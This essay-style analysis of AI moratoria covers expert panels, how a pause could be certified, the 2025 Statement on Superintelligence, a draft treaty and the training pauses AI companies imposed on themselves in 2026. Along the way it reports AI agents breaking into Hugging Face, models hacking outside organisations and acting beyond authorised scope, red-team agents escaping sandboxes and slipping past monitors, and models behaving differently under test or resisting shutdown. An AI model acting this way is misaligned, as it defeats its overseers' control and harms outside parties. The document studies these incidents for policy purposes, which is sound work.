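In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972), a physicist who directed the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, called a question trans-scientific if it is about facts and can be stated in scientific terms, but science cannot answer it. The chance of extinction from AI fits this definition well. One of Weinberg's examples was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations, an effect that would be so small that an experiment to detect it might need eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which nobody could measure without running a great many reactors for thousands of years. Weinberg argued that scientists cannot play the same part in policy on such questions as they do when science has a clear answer.

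A letter to the journal that published the paper, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed up questions that science can never answer with those that it cannot answer yet. In the case of AI, researchers may be unable to tell today whether a particular model has a hidden dangerous ability but able to tell in two years, so a pause could last until they know. There is no date by which they will know the probability of extinction. But a question that science can't settle may still have better and worse answers. Regulators, for example, set limits for low doses of radiation by extrapolating from the effects of higher ones, and few people would prefer no limit at all.

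When experts disagree, people without their training have to choose between them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that lay people can do better than trust blindly, and describes five kinds of evidence they can use to choose rationally. They can watch how the rivals answer each other's arguments, count how many other experts agree with each side, look at what qualified people think of the rivals, check for interests and biases, and compare track records. Agreement among many experts adds little if they all take their opinion from the same source. Goldman considers track records perhaps the most useful evidence, because a lay person can often check a prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, without understanding how the expert made it.

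These tests are less useful for AI than Goldman might have hoped. Both sides include eminent researchers, many people in the field have money or reputation at stake, and the track records do not favour either side's view of the long-term risk. Critics of his approach also argue that applying the tests properly takes expertise. An outsider who watches a debate may prefer the better speaker, and can't easily tell whether a researcher's salary has influenced a result. This objection is serious but weaker for narrow questions. The residents' board in Cambridge could judge the safety of one kind of laboratory, but it would have had much more trouble judging whether AI will destroy humanity.

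In his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Political authority, in Estlund's view, needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are or suspect them of a shared bias. He still thinks knowledge matters, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

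Estlund's argument counts against letting AI companies decide at least as much as against letting experts decide. The companies' engineers may understand the models better than anyone, but that does not entitle them to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. A company might reply that it only sells a product and gives nobody orders, but that answer is fair only if the risk is limited to its customers.

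The best reply to Estlund comes from emergencies, where there is no time to find a procedure that everyone accepts. In his own example, a flight attendant takes charge of helping the injured after a plane crash, and a passenger who refuses her instructions is in the wrong. Engineers who see a model escaping its test environment would have a similar claim to shut it down without asking anyone. But the attendant's authority ends when the rescue services arrive, and the engineers' claim would cover the first hours of a halt much better than a moratorium lasting years.

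## International expert panels on AI and what they can certify

A years-long moratorium on AI would need somebody to establish, on behalf of the whole field, whether the danger was still there, and nobody has that job yet. Two international expert groups report to governments on the science of AI, but neither recommends policies or orders pauses. Both include people who disagree about the risks, so their work gives some idea of what such a group can agree on.

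### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's own institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then an advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on a full draft.

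More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel, which could give only technical feedback. The nominators named in the report include China and the European Union but not the United States, home of most leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta still gave input as reviewers. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the text, so no government or company could veto a sentence.

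The contributors had very different views. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who thinks extinction estimates are useless for policy, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The report mostly presents disagreement as a range of views or a gap in the evidence. Its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, or even the chair. Readers can learn that experts disagree, but not how many contributors hold each view.

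According to the summary's forecast for 2030, for example, progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically". Shortages of data or energy might slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research might accelerate it. Few experts would object to this forecast, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to pause development, because a pause might be urgent if progress accelerates and pointless if it stalls.

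Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They want to help governments with what they call the evidence dilemma: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Deciding which mistake is worse requires a value judgement, so it makes sense for scientists to leave it to governments. Their reasons were probably practical too, since governments with such different policies were unlikely to back a document that told them what to do.

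An annual report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition, published in February, used evidence from before December 2025. It stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. People stopped the agents, so the statement may still be right under the report's definition. But a government that had to decide in July whether to halt similar agents would have found nothing about them in the report.

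### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to the panel's preliminary report (2026), the Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years, from all the world's regions and from fields including computer science, ethics and policy. Two come from the United States and two from China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

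The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. They present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution excludes military uses of AI. That is a serious gap for anyone considering a worldwide moratorium, since fear of falling behind a military rival is one of the main reasons states might refuse to join.

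The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in three months and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. According to the report, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share, which limits what any outside panel can know.

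At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), going further than the panel itself can under its mandate. This was consistent with the resolution, under which experts supply the evidence and politicians draw the conclusions, although neither the panel nor Guterres can order a pause.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in. According to the brief, researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control: a goal the AI's developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The brief concludes that stopping the agents this time is no assurance that people can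 reliably control more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

This is a fair amount of agreement for a group that includes both Bengio and Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. They still differed in emphasis at an event that day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral said that "investing in fear" was not very helpful. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A government could cite the brief to justify halting similar agents until their developers fix the faults the incident exposed, but the brief doesn't support a halt based on the probability of a catastrophe.

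Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared on the same day that AI must remain under human control and indicated that this requires an independent supervisory body. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* also reports that Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would need a way to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, which the current panel has no mandate to do. The states it convened would still have to decide how to respond.

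Governments may not accept the panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

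### The NeurIPS proposal and the climate panel

Both groups mostly summarise what researchers have already found. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes a separate process for reaching consensus at NeurIPS, a conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed and found no established process for reaching a scientific consensus on AI policy.

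Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials. A standing group would work on disputed questions year-round, a special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and the conference would hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. He proposes two topics. The first is which tests of AI models are valid enough to use in law. The second is how to decide which models a rule covers, since researchers disagree about whether training compute is a good proxy for risk. Both matter for a pause that begins at a capability threshold.

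His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts chooses authors from the nominees, balancing regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors must declare conflicts of interest at the start. They discuss the evidence, without voting, until they agree or establish that they cannot. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, describe the alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations.

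Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on smaller ones, such as the need for better measurements, or, failing that, on how to reduce the uncertainty. His example is the growing agreement that the risks of open models should be judged by how much the models add to existing risks, although experts still dispute how much that is.

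The reply is convincing for narrow questions, but climate scientists had two advantages that AI researchers lack, the first of which was a shared theory. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and later scientists argued mainly about the size and speed of the effect. AI researchers have no theory that predicts which dangerous abilities the next model will have, and Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

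By 1988, climate scientists also had the advantage of thirty years of continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air and more than a century of temperature records. A temperature from 1900 can still be compared with one from today, but an AI test stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they all pass it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

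AI researchers have the advantage that they can run an experiment on a model repeatedly and get an answer within days. This helps with the kind of topic Bommasani chose, but much less with estimating the chance of a catastrophe, where the climate precedent is also weakest. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes, where agreement is possible, and so may downplay extreme ones. Extreme outcomes are also what AI experts disagree about most.

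The IPCC has also taken 37 years to produce six full reports. Although it has established beyond reasonable dispute that people are warming the planet, governments still argue about how fast to cut emissions and who should pay.

### How a panel counts agreement

The word "consensus" can describe quite weak agreement. In spring 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to join a two-round policy Delphi study, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

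The experts rated most statements on a five-point scale. The researchers added the percentages for the two neighbouring answers with the most support. They called a total of at least 80% high consensus, at least 70% medium and at least 60% low.

One statement came close to describing a pause. It predicted that within a few years safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models. 41% of the experts rated this "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral middle of the scale, so the researchers recorded a high consensus on "neutral to unlikely". On desirability, 48% considered it desirable or very desirable, 24% considered it undesirable, and 29% were neutral. The researchers recorded a low consensus of 67% on "desirable to neutral", although slightly fewer than half the experts had favoured the restrictions. There were so few respondents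 that each accounted for almost five percentage points.

Ojanen and colleagues are open about all of this. A policy Delphi is meant to map disagreements rather than produce agreement, and they publish the full distribution of answers. They also explain that they let new people join in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers, which a conventional Delphi would do. But a minister who read only the word "consensus" could easily be misled. The choice of panel also matters, since four out of five respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation in a round that included one person from industry.

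### What certifying a pause would take

A panel that certified when a pause should start or end would first need a question specific enough to answer. Whether a particular model with a specified set of tools can break out of a standard closed environment is a much better question than whether advanced AI is safe, which is too vague. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that evaluators must examine the whole system, including its tools, surroundings and users. A certificate would therefore have to lapse when a company gave the model new tools or put it to a new use.

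Such a question is far easier to answer with yes than with no. One successful break-out proves that the model can do it. But a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so after 300 straight failures testers could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If the company ran the model a million times, even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand break-outs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A panel could therefore certify the danger that would start a pause much more easily than it could certify safety, so a pause that could end only with proof of safety might last a very long time.

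The panel would also need to choose which company data it sees and receive it without the kind of cuts Anthropic made to METR's published report. Some methods of checking whether a model is deceiving its testers require access to its internal workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A UN resolution cannot force a company to hand anything over, so national laws would have to. The panel could keep trade secrets confidential, but its members would have to see everything relevant to the question before they voted.

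Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS has the same problem, since it depends heavily on the AI industry for money and the industry is represented in its leadership. He thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage these conflicts, but a reviewer's employer rarely stands to lose billions if a paper is rejected. The US biosecurity board that dealt with the bird flu papers offers a better model. Federal agencies took part in it without a vote, and company scientists could do the same on an AI panel. Voting members would have to give up shares in AI companies and wait several years before working for one.

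Finally, the panel would need a voting rule. The IPCC can manage without one because its reports can describe several views, but a panel deciding on a pause would have to answer yes or no. The choice of rule can change the outcome. The biosecurity board voted 12–6 to publish one of the bird flu papers, which is a two-thirds majority, so a three-quarters rule would have reversed the result.

The default when a panel certifies nothing matters as much as the number of votes required. If a 40-member panel needs 30 votes to certify anything and splits evenly over whether a model is dangerous, it can certify neither danger nor safety. Development then continues if the law requires a certificate of danger to start a pause, but stops if the law requires a certificate of safety to continue. The voting rule therefore decides who bears the burden of proof. That is a value judgement, so the government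 or legislature that sets up the panel should choose the rule before anyone knows how the vote will go. A demand for "broad scientific consensus", such as the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, leaves the rule undecided until somebody specifies how many experts must agree.

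## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text. The signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in place by withholding their support.

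### How it differs from a six-month pause

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the statement. So did the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and the Pope's adviser on AI. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch.

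Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement specifies no duration and covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving their models until they risked building one. thezvi, who declined to sign the earlier letter but signed this one, points out that its loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly slow anyone down in that time. But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a cautious government would have to stop companies well before they could build one, and the ban might then cover ordinary models too.

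Russell told Hardin that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the ban would still be a moratorium, and safety is only one of its two conditions. The other is public buy-in, and people could refuse a perfectly safe superintelligence because they did not want to lose their jobs to it.

### The four combinations

| Do scientists agree it is safe? | Does the public want it? | What happens to the ban |
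|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It may end |
| Yes | No | It stays, because the public objects |
| No | Yes | It stays, because scientists are not convinced |
| No | No | It stays |

If scientists and the public both agree, the statement allows the ban to end but does not require it. A government could keep the ban for another reason, such as fear of what a hostile state would do with the technology.

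If scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely but the public does not support it, the public can keep the ban without showing that the scientists are wrong. Under the statement, people can decide for themselves whether the benefits are worth having, which experts cannot decide for them.

The ban is harder to defend in the opposite case. Suppose most people want a superintelligence because it might cure their illnesses, and they know that scientists disagree about the danger. Without scientific consensus, the ban would remain against the majority's wishes. One defence is that voters may choose such a rule in advance, as they have let regulators keep untested medicines off the market. Another is that a majority in one country cannot accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

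Developers currently have neither kind of agreement, and researchers' estimates of the risk still differ widely. The burden of proof falls entirely on developers, because the ban ends only if enough scientists and enough voters say yes. Undecided people in either group would therefore also help to keep it in place.

### What the statement leaves undefined

The introduction to the statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin writes "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but was poor at managing people might meet Hardin's definition but not the introduction's.

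The statement does not define who counts as a scientist or what share of them makes a consensus "broad". The Nobel laureates who signed include a physicist and an economist, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Who is counted could determine whether there is a consensus, since the safety researchers in Field's survey were far more worried than the other academics.

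The word "safely" raises another difficulty. thezvi does not believe anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that people would instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists would then have to agree on both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. The second question requires a value judgement, although this half of the test was supposed to be about facts.

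Public buy-in could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. It also matters which countries' people are counted. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nigeria, but Americans, about 4% of the world's population, would hardly count in a worldwide majority. If every country had to agree, a single small state could keep the ban in force for everyone. The statement also does not say whether the ban would return if support collapsed a year after it was lifted.

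### The poll behind the statement

The institute released a poll to show that buy-in is lacking. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

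Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that, when asked how such AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. These two groups make up the 64% that the campaign quotes. Another 16% gave answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous, and 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

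Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents this as the share who support the status quo, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Hardin that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His 95% includes people who were unsure and roughly one in ten who would leave the matter to normal business, so the 64% is a much better measure of opposition.

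The 30% who said never also pose a problem for the statement, because they would keep the ban even if scientists declared the technology safe. If they never changed their minds, support for lifting it could not rise above 70%, so a government that defined "strong" buy-in as three-quarters of the public would make the ban permanent.

Respondents rated several approaches to regulation separately, and many seem to have supported more than one. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group supported unrestricted development.

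Among people who scored well on a quiz about current AI, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only once proven safe, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. This is limited evidence that informed people are more cautious, because scoring well partly depended on knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which are reasons to worry. People who worked in AI were much more relaxed, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

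The firm also asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Respondents most favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators, followed by independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, about half of respondents supported scientific organisations, counting both kinds together. Many people would apparently leave much of the decision to experts, although those with the lowest quiz scores put the companies first.

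### Whether any technology could pass

A reader commenting on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none has. Regulators demand evidence that a new medicine is safe, but they examine one product at a time, and nobody asks the public whether it wants the product. Under a strict reading of the statement, Harvard's recombinant DNA laboratory would have stayed shut in 1977, because biologists still disagreed about the danger after the residents' board had approved the work.

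The signatories can answer that the usual standard is too low because no earlier technology threatened to kill everyone. That is a fair reply if the threat is real, but experts disagree about whether it is. The comparison with earlier technologies still suggests that such a ban could last for a very long time even if superintelligence turned out to be safe.

### The dispute with Dean Ball

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement silly and counterproductive, and complained that nobody would enjoy signing a concrete version of it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first say they care about something and work out the plans later, as opponents of slavery did. Tegmark added that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball accepted the comparison with slavery but thought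 a ban on child labour was far easier to put into practice. Neither of those campaigns also had to decide when the banned practice could safely resume.

Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to a ban lasting until somebody proves superintelligence safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had assumed that the conditions were a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball.

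Ball explained the objection in a debate with Tegmark, hosted by Shapira and transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that researchers have to build a superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, and test it in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, he said, only a specially authorised group could do that, so the ban would create a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". Alexander asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing, and thezvi denied that the world has to choose between a race and an organisation with unchecked power.

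Ball is partly right that the statement is circular. Researchers can test methods of control on weaker systems and argue about how far the results carry over. But a method that works on a weaker system may fail on a stronger one, so many scientists would probably withhold their agreement until someone had tried it on the stronger one. The statement makes no exception for such a trial.

Ball also argued that a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning useful things. He expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will outdo every lawyer and programmer, without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept and make companies show independent experts with no money at stake that their system is unlikely to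 cause them. His model was the rule that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that the reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

Ball replied that aviation regulators check many specific things, such as the metal in a turbine blade, rather than making anyone prove that a plane will never crash. He argued that because AI can do almost anything, its regulator would need very broad powers, and threatened industries would use those powers to block any model that eliminated jobs. He accepted that lawsuits cannot remedy a disaster that costs more than the company owns. When he said that a company would be liable for the harm it caused, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball was not persuaded that extinction was likely, and he doubted that the leading companies would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government.

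Ball's position leaves most of the decision with the companies until something goes wrong. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting works for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but it would not help against the one Tegmark has in mind.

Tegmark was no longer defending quite the same rule as the statement. In the system he described to Shapira, approval by independent experts replaces broad scientific consensus, and the public has no separate vote once its representatives have set the standards. Ball called this a licensing system, not a ban. Such a system would be easier to run than the statement's rule, but it would take away the public's veto.

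### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty in November 2025 to show how such a ban could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. These limits would affect ordinary AI development from the first day because the researchers want a wide safety margin.

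An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. An amendment would take effect for every country as soon as the council's members agreed on it. The paper argues that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can act quickly.

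The treaty has no end date and no article on how the ban would end. The paper suggests possible conditions for ending it: a field of safety research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. None of these would bind the council, which could amend the treaty whenever both governments wished. Scientists would have no veto, and the paper does not list public buy-in as a condition.

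If the US and Chinese governments disagreed about lifting the ban, it would stay, so the burden of proof would still fall on whoever wanted to end it. But either government could also block a tightening. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the training limit for thirty days, after which keeping it lower would need the council's approval. The limit might need lowering because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If the ban on research failed to stop this and the council deadlocked over lowering the limit, the ban would in effect loosen without a vote. After three years, a permitted run could achieve what takes about 27 times as much computation today.

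The draft partly bears out Ball's prediction, since it suggests developing superintelligence through one authorised project. The paper concedes that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that without a treaty a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control it.

Countries outside the council would have much less say than those on it. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If a country that had left or never joined tried to build a superintelligence, the treaty would allow its members to sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

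The treaty could follow the statement more closely by letting the council lift the ban only after an independent panel certified that scientists agreed and the people of each member state had voted in favour. But China holds no free national elections, so an official vote there would be poor evidence that the public agreed.

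## Pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted training more than once in 2026, and each withheld at least one finished model from the public. No government ordered them to. Both companies have policies on when to stop, but most of these pauses began with a security incident or a new decision by management.

### How a safety policy should trigger a halt

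The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form of such a policy. If a model has a certain ability, the company will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. In the paper's main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguards must prevent customers from easily getting that help from the model.

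Under the policy, a company first defines a dangerous ability as a capability threshold, then tests each new model for it. If a model may have the ability, staff compare the existing safeguards with the required ones. Someone at the company then decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. The procedure doesn't always lead to a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and the company released the model with stricter protections.

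This approach lets people agree on what to do if AI becomes dangerous without having to agree on how soon that will happen. The Carnegie paper also expressed the hope that companies would try out rules that governments could later enforce.

But the company makes the value judgements. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would fall below that threshold. OpenAI set the threshold high deliberately so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and says its other safeguards cover smaller harms. It did not need anyone outside the company to agree to this choice.

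The company can also change its promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic put Opus 4 on the third level, it had published capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website showed the change, but the main list of revisions did not include it.

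A much larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) attributes the change to competition. A test that finds a dangerous ability could therefore stop Anthropic's work when it is well ahead of its rivals, but not when it is level with them. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

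### The pauses and what ended them

In every case in the table, the company itself decided to pause. The pauses came in the same year that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Pause | Stated reason | What continued | Condition for resuming | What outsiders could verify |
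|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face break-in | Existing products | OpenAI's own judgement | The break-in, which METR investigated, but not the pause |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Existing products and the launch of another model | Confidence in new safeguards | A software flaw found during the pause, now on public record |
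| OpenAI, from late September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Sales of other models | None reported | That the model is not on sale |
| Anthropic, summer: some training, for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | Existing products | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | Smaller research runs, sales and new releases | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | That it told investors of a delay, but not the original date |

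The August halt covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models being prepared for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could join a drive to secure its systems.

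During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. Some escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI kept launching products during those 11 days. Freedom Bunker reports that the company unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after it restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

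Anthropic's summer halt followed two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave its pretraining researchers similar tasks. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). This is the most specific condition for ending a pause in any of the five cases, though Anthropic both wrote it and decided when a team had met it.

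The delay to Anthropic's next model is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. The security work mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 others are to follow. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

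Anthropic has also held back finished models. Amodei says it withheld its Mythos model from the public between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead as a result. It is now withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

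### Amodei's case for acting voluntarily

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had come to favour a slowdown. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even one or two extra years of this research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

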